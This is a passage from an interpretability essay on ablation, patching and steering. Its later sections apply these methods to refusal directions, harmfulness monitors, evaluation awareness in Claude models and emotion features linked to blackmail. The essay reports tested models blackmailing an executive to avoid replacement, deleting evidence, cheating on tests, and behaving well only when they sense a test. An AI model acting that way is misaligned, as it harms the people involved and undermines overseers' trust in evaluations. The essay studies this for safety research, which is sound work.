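- activation patching along v: h′ = h + (v·s − v·h)v, where s is the activation at the same place in another run
- steering: h′ = h + αv, where the researcher chooses the strength α

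In an earlier example, the activation (5, 1) was the sum of a French part, (3, 3), and a question part, (2, −2). Ablating the French feature leaves (2, −2). Patching in the French part of another text, say (1, 1), gives (3, −1). Steering towards French by adding (4, 4) gives (9, 5). The question part stays the same each time because the two directions are at right angles. At other angles, changing one feature would also change the other.

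Patching can also replace a component's whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves one component's activation from this run and inserts it into the same component while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are.

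To compare effects across prompts, researchers often divide each effect by the largest change they could expect. Suppose the logit difference is −2 in the run they change and 4 in the run they copy from, so the largest expected change is 6 points. A patch that raises the difference from −2 to 1 has produced 3 of those 6 points, or 50%.

A random control should match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts for about 0.02% of the squared size on average. Removing it would hardly change anything, so almost any direction from a probe would look important by comparison. Another control is to replace the whole activation to check that the output can respond to changes there. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* used this control, so the small effects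 it found for information about emotion can't be due to an unresponsive layer.

Steering strength also needs a limit. A common method adds α(μ₁ − μ₀) to the activation, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average activations for two classes of input. At α = 1, this moves the average activation of the first class to that of the second, and larger values overshoot. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested values of α from 0.1 to 5. Reporting the effect at several strengths, along with the range of v·h on real text, shows whether the effect occurs within that range. If it occurs only outside that range, the result does not show that the feature is decision-relevant.

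### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature is necessary for an action in a given context if removing it changes the action. It is sufficient if adding it to a run that lacked it produces the action. Ablation tests necessity, while adding the feature by patching or steering tests sufficiency, and the two tests can give different results for the same feature.

During an alert, the bank's screening program stops an ordinary weekday payment to a new payee. The new-payee feature c is necessary for this decision, because removing it lowers the score z from 2 to −1. Adding c to an ordinary payment to a known payee is sufficient to stop that payment during an alert, but has no effect on other days.

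If the payment during the alert is also large, removing either c or the large-amount feature a leaves z above 0. Either feature is then sufficient, so neither is necessary. A researcher who ran only these ablations would conclude that the program uses neither the amount nor the payee.

### Matching brackets

Sharma and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their bracket-closing networks, small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. After "([{}", for example, the most recent unclosed bracket is "[", so the next closing bracket must be "]". The main networks closed distant pairs correctly at least 98.2% of the time.

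A linear probe's estimates of depth, the number of open brackets, had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. In networks trained on harder versions of the task, the probe explained 71–89% of the variance in depth, but removing the directions it used did not reduce accuracy.

Removing two of the directions for the distance between brackets had no effect, while removing two random directions cut accuracy by 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing eight distance directions cut accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random ones. This is unusual, because a random control normally does less damage than removing the directions under test. The random directions presumably overlapped with ones the output depends on, while the distance directions mostly did not.

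The results for attention were much clearer. At each closing bracket, the second layer directed at least 98% of its attention to the matching open bracket. Blocking this link cut accuracy by 0.967 on the harder versions of the task, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

To find where the network retrieves the bracket type, Sharma and colleagues replaced an open bracket with one of another type, which made the network close it wrongly. They then copied in activations from the original run at the closing position. Activations from before the second attention step did not help, while those from after it restored the right answer every time. Recovery after that step was inevitable, because everything the network computes from then on depends only on the restored activation, so the informative result is the lack of recovery before it.

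Inside the attention step, however, the same kind of directions seemed to matter. Removing 8 probe directions from the vectors that determine where the network attends cut attention to the correct bracket by 0.78, and removing 32 cut it by 0.89. The first ablations did not show this because Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the final layer's output, where an ablation comes too late to affect attention. The conclusion that the network does not use these directions therefore holds only for those first ablations.

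Even this correction is uncertain, because the paper reports no random control for the test inside attention. Removing eight random directions elsewhere did a lot of harm, so part of the drop may be general damage.

### Counting objects

Huang and Chang found mismatches in both directions. Their 12-layer image model counts up to ten black shapes. It has one token for each square patch of the image and an extra CLS token, from which it computes its answer. The model answers 2 for an image with two objects, A and B, and 1 for a copy of the image without B.

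In the early layers, moving B's token from the original into the copy changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, moving A's token did the same, and moving it from the copy into the original changed the answer from 2 to 1. A is in both images, so a token that represented only A would have changed nothing. By the middle layers, A's token evidently carries some information about the rest of the image, although probes recovered the count poorly from such tokens.

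In the last layers, the object tokens were easy to read but no longer affected the answer. Similarly, probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but replacing that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token. Replacing the CLS token in those layers has little effect because later layers keep updating it. Once the transfer ends, the object tokens cannot affect the answer, whatever they contain.

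The information in the middle layers seems to be incomplete as well as hard to read. In one test, the original had three objects and the copy had only one of them. Moving the shared object's token raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The experiments moved whole tokens, so they do not show which feature inside a token changed the answer.

| | Changing it affected the output | Changing it had little or no effect |
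|---|---|---|
| **Probes read it well** | Part of speech in BERT; most recent open bracket; CLS token in the last layers | Phrase starts in BERT; bracket depth (when removed from the activations); object tokens in the last layers; CLS token in the middle layers |
| **Probes read it poorly** | Object tokens in the middle layers | CLS token in the early layers |

A researcher who intervened only on properties that probes read well would have missed the object tokens in the middle layers.

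### Effects that interventions miss

Bracket depth shows how an ablation can miss an effect by coming too late. Ablations can also fail when a network has a backup. Suppose a model outputs Yes when z is above 0, and

z = 4 max(p, q) − 2

where p and q are two signals with the same content.

| p | q | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | No |

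When both signals are 1, removing either one alone changes neither the output nor the score. Removing both changes the output, so together they determine it completely. In a run where both are 0, adding either one produces Yes. A test of sufficiency would therefore detect each signal's effect on the output, which the single ablations missed.

Sharma and colleagues found a real backup when they trained four copies of the same kind of network, from different random starting points, to make verbs agree with their subjects. In three copies, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also carried some of the information through the first layer, so its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked that attention in both layers.

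Some backups are inactive until another component fails, so looking for duplicate signals in an ordinary run would not reveal them. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work on large language models in which later components became active after researchers removed an earlier one.

The choice of layer can also hide an effect. In one of the speech models, replacing the emotion information outside the model's output directions had almost no effect at layer 16. At layer 20, it had as much effect as replacing the information along the output directions, but the effect was smaller in layers closer to the output. The study also replaced only four directions at a time, so it could have missed information spread over many more.

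### Unnatural activations

Interventions can also produce effects that do not reflect how the network normally works, for example by creating activations no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, creates (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the circle. The same problem arises for almost any other shape.

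Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains one or a few directions so that patching along them produces the output a hypothesis predicts. Grant and colleagues also cite published experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

An unnatural activation is harmless if whatever is unusual about it doesn't affect the later layers. But it may activate a pathway that real inputs never activate. The output can then change exactly as the researcher predicted, through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use to produce it.

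### A pathway that only the patch activates

Makelov and colleagues built a small example of this. A network turns its input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is 0 for every input.

Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The output changes because the patch uses the variation in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which the network otherwise never uses. The result therefore wrongly suggests that this direction carries x to the output.

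They found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John hands some milk to, the model should answer "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names. They looked for it in the small network inside one layer, a network that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.

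| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The small network's whole hidden activation | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |

Patching the learned direction had a large effect, but patching the whole activation, which includes that direction, did not help at all. Most of the effect also depended on a part of the direction that does nothing by itself. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

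Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test behind the last row would also reject good explanations. In the three-number network, (0, 0, 1) is the obvious direction for x, and patching along it gives the correct output of 5. By their calculation, removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output reduces the output to 1.8, so the test would classify this direction as an illusion too.

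That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as in the patching formula above, makes the output 5 again. The same happens with the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network, with or without this rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden numbers makes the directions exchange roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

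Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The learned direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often contribute to one answer, and three components with effects as large as this direction's would together be enough to change it.

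Finally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", arguing that if patching a direction changes the output, that is a real fact about the network. This is correct, but a researcher who wants to explain an ordinary answer needs to know what happens without the patch. The effect of patching the whole activation is better evidence about that.

### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that when an activation is the sum of parts at right angles, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-number network, which is linear, the sum is exact:

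| Direction patched, from x = 5 into x = 1 | Change in y |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| Whole activation | +4 |

The first two effects cancel in any natural run, but patching along only one of the two directions breaks the cancellation. More generally, a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

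A method that rewards larger effects tends to find parts of an activation that change the output more when patched than the whole activation does. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, the published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for patching the whole activation. In a test with movie reviews, patching one learned direction in the last activation of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

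They also mapped six small models and found 4,630 places where patching the whole activation had no clear effect. At 4,300 of these, patching a direction found by DAS had an effect, though usually a small one. A map based on DAS alone would suggest that the models use nearly all of these places.

They therefore recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation beside that of each learned direction, and attributing any amount by which the direction's effect is larger to its training. The check takes a few forward passes for each pair of inputs, but it is not conclusive. The misleading direction in the three-number network would pass, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues also found another direction in GPT-2 that would fail, because it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole activation at the same place. Further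 experiments convinced them that the model does use this direction.

Backup copies of a signal can also affect the check. If another place contains the same signal, patching the whole activation at one place may change nothing even though the network uses the signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allow for this by also patching each place together with one other.

Directions found by subtracting one class average from another are less likely to produce excessive effects, because the calculation doesn't favor larger effects. Across most of the maps, patching along these directions had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole activation. This result covers only patching, though researchers often use such directions for steering.

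### How common hidden pathways are

In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions rely on an unnatural pathway. Liu and Chen solved this problem by planting such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off and repeated the intervention to see whether its success had depended on them.

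Trained interventions easily found the planted pathways. In one task, the models had to continue phrases like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When DAS was trained on models whose planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successful interventions worked mostly through those pathways.

Checking whether the patched activation looked natural did not expose these false successes. On the pronoun task, successes that relied on a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than the other successes. Liu and Chen got better results by repeating the run with every later unit held within its normal range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This test identified the false successes well (AUROC 0.82–1.00) when the pathway drove single units out of range, but it was much less reliable when every unit stayed within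 its range and only their combination was unusual.

They used the same method to look for hidden pathways in the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions seemed to depend on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task did, but only when they barred DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information. Ordinary interventions therefore seem to rely on such pathways rarely, although the method could have missed unusual combinations of units.

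Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest that an edit trained to remove a behaviour might also act through a hidden pathway, one the network does not normally use, and suppress the behaviour while leaving its original cause in place. Nobody has tested this yet. An overseer who sees only that the behaviour has stopped could not tell whether the edit removed the cause, and if it did not, a different prompt might bring the behaviour back.

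## Three behaviours worked through: refusal, evaluation awareness and blackmail

A program can check whether a model has closed a bracket or counted shapes correctly. Safety researchers have used the same interventions to study behaviours that are harder to grade and matter more to an overseer: refusing a harmful request, behaving well because the situation looks like a test, and blackmailing somebody. For each behaviour, this section covers what the model represents, what changes its action, how researchers showed this, and which decision an overseer could make differently as a result.

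### Refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend largely on one direction in its activations. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests too, such as one for three health benefits of yoga. Researchers often assumed that the direction represented harmfulness.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. The model has processed the entire instruction by both points. Because the model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, the cases that can separate harmfulness from refusal are its mistakes, where it answered a harmful request or refused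 a harmless one.

At the end of the instruction, the activations for these mistakes were closest to those for equally harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they were closest to those for requests that got the same response. For example, a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction and harmless ones by the end of the prompt.

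The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, at the first point, gives a harmfulness direction. Adding it to the activations for a harmless instruction also made the model refuse, so refusal rates alone could not show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a question for which the two directions should produce different answers. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if it could not. The model normally answered "No", and it still did with the refusal direction added. With the harmfulness direction added, it answered "Certainly".

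The cake example alone doesn't show that the refusal direction has any effect. But when the same question is about a bomb, adding the direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which here means that making a bomb is harmless. A direction that represented harmfulness would not do that, so this one seems to promote words that often begin a refusal, whatever they mean in context.

In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that a model that answers "No" to a question has not refused anything. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which may be only to produce refusal words, and that it is an open question whether models also represent the idea of declining to answer. The objection also applies to the usual way of grading these experiments, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains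 a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

The harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families, though its size varies from layer to layer. Despite the low similarity, adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals, so later layers presumably use it to compute whether to refuse. But for some prompts that get past a model's safety training, the harmfulness signal stayed high while the refusal signal was low. Retraining models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

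A monitor that reads the model's harmfulness signal can catch a harmful request that the model is about to answer, or a harmless one that it is about to refuse. Reading the refusal direction is less useful because it mostly predicts what the model is about to do anyway. Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness monitor called Latent Guard. On prompts that try to persuade Qwen2 to help with something harmful, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for this task. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) combines probes from several layers into a similar detector, which outperformed open-source guard models while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

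A study limited to features that determine the model's action could have stopped at the refusal direction and missed the harmfulness direction, which is the better signal for monitoring. Still, a single harmfulness direction is unlikely to be enough for a monitor. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* also found that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions. An overseer would therefore have to test the monitor on each kind of harm she cares about.

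### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios, each with an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model misbehaved in none of them, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But in more than 80% of its responses, the new model also wrote that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

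Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure the effect. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's middle layers and compared an early version of the model with the final one on tests of misconduct. Several features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity had increased most. The researchers picked four such features, including one for writing about AI safety, and found six more by other means. They also made four directions from pairs of sentences, for example by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the one for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then subtracted each of the 14 directions in turn, at every token, and ran the tests again.

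| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misconduct, unchanged model | Misconduct after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented scenarios, every direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but most either raised misconduct to between 1% and 5% or did not raise it at all. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. None caused misconduct, so a push of that size in an arbitrary direction is not enough to cause it. The control is less informative about the directions made from sentence pairs, because those had different lengths.

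The random features also do not rule out the explanation that a direction combines "this is a test" with something about ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it removes both. Anthropic could not exclude this but considers it unlikely, because neither the sentence pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct.

In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has leaked a company's techniques to students and learns that a scan will soon expose the leak. Normally, it refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. After the researchers subtracted a direction that represents being tested, it completed its routine work and deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. However, the model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about it, which is unusual when it misbehaves without intervention.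 The researchers suggest that it may have taken every available action without considering the ethics, or that the subtraction may have impaired its reasoning.

In longer conversations run by an AI auditor, subtracting the feature for fake or suspicious content had a broader effect. In one conversation, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the policy. In most of the added misconduct, the model followed harmful instructions, and very little looked like the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles, which doesn't require an intention to fool anyone.

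The researchers also looked for the effect in runs without any intervention. They sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, because the final one mentioned tests too often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the strength of the four original features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. These features therefore explain a small part of why the model behaves well in one run and badly in another, much less than the change from 0% to 8% might suggest.

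### What the 8% measures

There are reasons to think the model's true rate of misconduct is lower than 8%, and others to think it is higher. The difference between 8% and 0% therefore may not measure how much the model changes its behaviour for examiners.

The 8% figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and the researchers had tuned the strength of the subtraction to produce the largest visible effects without garbling the output. Picking the maximum tends to exaggerate an effect. Some of it may also reflect impaired judgement, as in the deleted files. But subtracting one direction probably leaves other signs of a test in the activations, and a model without any of them might behave worse. The estimate is also imprecise, since 8 cases in 100 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%.

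Even a perfect subtraction would give the rate only for these scenarios, which always offer a temptation and resemble some that Anthropic used in training. The experiment doesn't measure how often real tasks offer a comparable temptation. If one in 10,000 did and the model misbehaved in 8% of those, it would misbehave in 8 tasks per million. If one in 100 did, it would misbehave in 800 per million.

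The experiment does support the claim that the 0% rate depended partly on the model recognising the test. How much this matters depends on the decision. An overseer choosing between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 would prefer Sonnet 4.5 on this measure whether its rate was 0% or 9%, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of cases. But the experiment could have changed her choice, because when the researchers ran it on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, some directions raised misconduct above Sonnet 4's rate.

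The result mattered more for an overseer deciding how far to trust the tests. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic evaluations and recommended that developers routinely examine a model's internals before release. In the system card for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the company chose not to publish full results for its blackmail, murder and financial-crime scenarios. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that the model often recognized these scenarios as tests and that it didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour. Anthropic based this decision mainly on what the model wrote, which can be read without interpretability tools. The internal evidence from Sonnet 4.5 gave the company reason to expect that a model could recognize a test without saying so, as later happened with Claude Opus 4.6.

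### Evaluation awareness in later models

Anthropic repeated the subtraction on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but that deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even after the subtraction, misconduct remained below the levels of two earlier models that had nothing subtracted. This matches Sonnet 4.5, where the subtraction mainly made the model more compliant.

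Evaluation awareness has become more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

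This score does not establish influence, because a judge who connects a reading with a choice has not tested whether the choice would change without the awareness. In a post, cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious, because awareness could make a model look worse than it is. In an example from OpenAI, a model correctly recognizes a test of whether it will reject dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that it will earn a reward for following them.

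A simpler experiment changes the prompt and leaves the activations alone. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went only from 57% to 53%. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

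This method avoids the worry about unnatural activations because the model processes an ordinary sentence. But the sentence is ambiguous, since it might also suggest that somebody disapproves of cheating. The results are tentative and cover only one environment, which peralice chose because it seemed the most telling. The model may already have suspected a test without the extra line, so 34% can't be taken as the rate for a model that suspects nothing. Still, the difference between the two versions is large, and an overseer who assumed that Fable 5.1's successor would be equally insensitive to such hints would have been wrong.

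Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning about its own results, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. A critic argues in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that one of the card's tempting scenarios was easy to recognize, and that in at least half of the cases the model reasoned about how it would be graded. These counts rely on the model's written reasoning, so they miss any awareness it did not write down.

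Developers and outside evaluators can agree about a model's behaviour but disagree about its cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 put pressure on a real software developer. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. This matters to overseers because an improvement that depends on recognizing a test may disappear in ordinary use.

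Researchers could check whether subtraction gives the right answer by applying it to models whose behaviour outside evaluations they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently during evaluations, and such models would make this check possible.

### Emotion concepts and blackmail

In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model plays an assistant at a company and has access to the company's email. The assistant learns that the company is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. It can use the affair to threaten him.

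In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues examined whether representations of emotion affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does in this situation. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated properties.

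The resulting directions respond to meaning as well as wording. When the researchers changed only the dose in a sentence about painkillers, from a safe amount to a dangerous one, the emotion readings changed. The researchers call the effect of these representations on behaviour "functional emotions", and state that the term does not imply that the model feels anything.

For the blackmail experiments, the researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. They ran six variants of the prompt 50 times each. Variants that led to more blackmail had higher readings for "desperate" and lower ones for "calm", even before the model began its response. This result is only suggestive, because the six prompts can differ in many ways besides desperation. The researchers then steered the model in one version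 of the scenario.

| Intervention (5% of the average activation's size) | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

Desperation also affected how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added.

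Other emotions had less consistent effects. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Adding a little anger raised the blackmail rate, but adding more lowered it again because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of threatening Kyle. Strongly subtracting "calm" often led the model to do the same. A grader who counts only blackmail would record these runs as an improvement.

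### Several features for desperation

A direction averaged over stories may combine several features that affect behaviour differently. Goel and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in May 2026, in the note that also described the two features for green. They found several features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 that activated on similar texts and promoted similar words. Haiku normally recognizes the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features made it blackmail when amplified. That feature was also the only one whose downstream connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it.

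This shows what the feature can do. It does not show that the feature has ever caused Haiku to blackmail anybody, since the unchanged model refused and there was no act to explain. A small example makes the difference clearer. Suppose a model blackmails when z is above 0, and

z = d + 3g − 2

where d is desperation, which lies between 0 and 1 on real inputs, and g is 1 if the model has an instruction to protect itself at any cost and 0 otherwise. Without the instruction, z is between −2 and −1, so the model never blackmails. With it, z is between 1 and 2, so the model always does. Desperation makes no difference in either case. But if a researcher sets d to 3 in a run without the instruction, z rises to 1 and the model blackmails. The same thing happened with the weekend feature in the bank's program when it was 11.

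To show that desperation caused an observed act, she would need to start from a run in which the model blackmailed without intervention. She would then lower d to a value that occurs on similar, less desperate inputs and check whether the blackmail stops. In the example above it would continue, so she would correctly look to the instruction for the cause.

The April experiments come closer to this standard because the unchanged model did blackmail in 22% of runs, and subtracting desperation stopped it. But Sofroniew and colleagues give the steering strength as a share of the activation's size and the natural readings in standard deviations, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the subtraction stayed within the normal range. Adding happiness or sadness also reduced blackmail. If many different changes can do this, the drop after subtracting desperation is weak evidence that desperation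 caused the blackmail.

Goel and colleagues suggest that their method can help overseers focus monitoring on the feature that leads to action, though they present the work as preliminary. Even the right feature would need a carefully chosen threshold. In the April study, the reading for desperation also rose during an ordinary coding session, when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to finish. An alarm based on desperation alone could go off whenever a long task runs short of tokens.

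| | Refusal | Evaluation awareness | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model represents | Whether a request is harmful, separately from whether to refuse it | Signs that a situation is fake, fictional or a test | Desperation, calm and other emotion concepts |
| What changed the action | Adding either the harmfulness or the refusal direction produced refusals | Subtracting some of 14 directions raised misconduct from 0% to at most 8–9% | Adding desperation raised blackmail from 22% to 72% in Sonnet 4.5; amplifying one feature produced it in Haiku 4.5 |
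| Most useful comparison | A question about harm to which the two directions give different answers | Ten random features of matched length | Other emotions, and similar-looking features for desperation |
| Main doubt | Directions differ between kinds of harm | Subtraction may impair judgement or leave some awareness in place | Amplification may exceed the normal range |
| Overseer's decision | Which signal a safeguard should monitor (proposed) | How far to trust a good test result | Which features to monitor (proposed) |

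## Searching for features that do not matter yet

The research on refusal, evaluation awareness and blackmail began with behaviours that researchers already had a reason to test. A feature that affects none of the tested behaviours scores zero, whether it will stay harmless or start changing the model's decisions later. The main risk of studying only what affects present behaviour is that a team will assume a feature with no effect yet will never have one.

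A dormant feature can come to matter by three routes:

- The model meets a context that never appeared in testing, as when a fraud alert makes new payees matter to the bank's program.
- Further training strengthens the feature or connects it to an action.
- The model's goal or its options change, so that it can use information it previously had no use for.

### A summary built for one goal

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the third route in general terms. They describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. They often group states that differ only in irrelevant features, a practice called state abstraction. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues point out in *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning* that this reduces both the computation and the data an agent needs.

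What counts as irrelevant depends on what the summary has to preserve. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman distinguished five possibilities, from the most detailed to the least:

1. the reward and the next state for every action
2. the long-run value of every action, whatever the decision-maker does afterwards
3. the long-run value of every action, if the decision-maker acts optimally afterwards
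4. the best action and its value
5. the best action only

They proved that planning with any of the first four kinds of summary gives an optimal policy for the original task. Planning with the fifth can fail, even though it preserves the right action for every state. Suppose a robot can enter one of two rooms, and the best action in both is to press a button. Pressing it is worth 10 in one room and 1 in the other. The fifth kind of summary can merge the rooms because the best action is the same, so someone who plans with it can't tell which room the robot should enter.

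The same three researchers, Walsh, Li and Littman, extended this work to new tasks in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. They describe a small grid world with four features: horizontal position, vertical position, a color and a counter.

| What the summary preserves | Features it keeps |
|---|---|
| Value of every action, with optimal choices afterwards | Both positions and the color |
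| Best action and its value | Both positions |
| Best action only | Horizontal position |

A policy planned for a new version of the task using only horizontal position was not optimal. To choose features for a new task, Walsh and colleagues keep every feature that was relevant in at least one earlier task. With enough earlier tasks, their guarantees for the first four kinds of summary still hold. They warn that the chosen features may not be enough if there were few earlier tasks or the new one is rare.

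Ranking features by how often they flip the model's action resembles the last row of the table. Measuring changes in the score is closer to the first row, but the extra detail does not help if the tests leave out the relevant contexts, such as fraud alerts in the bank's program.

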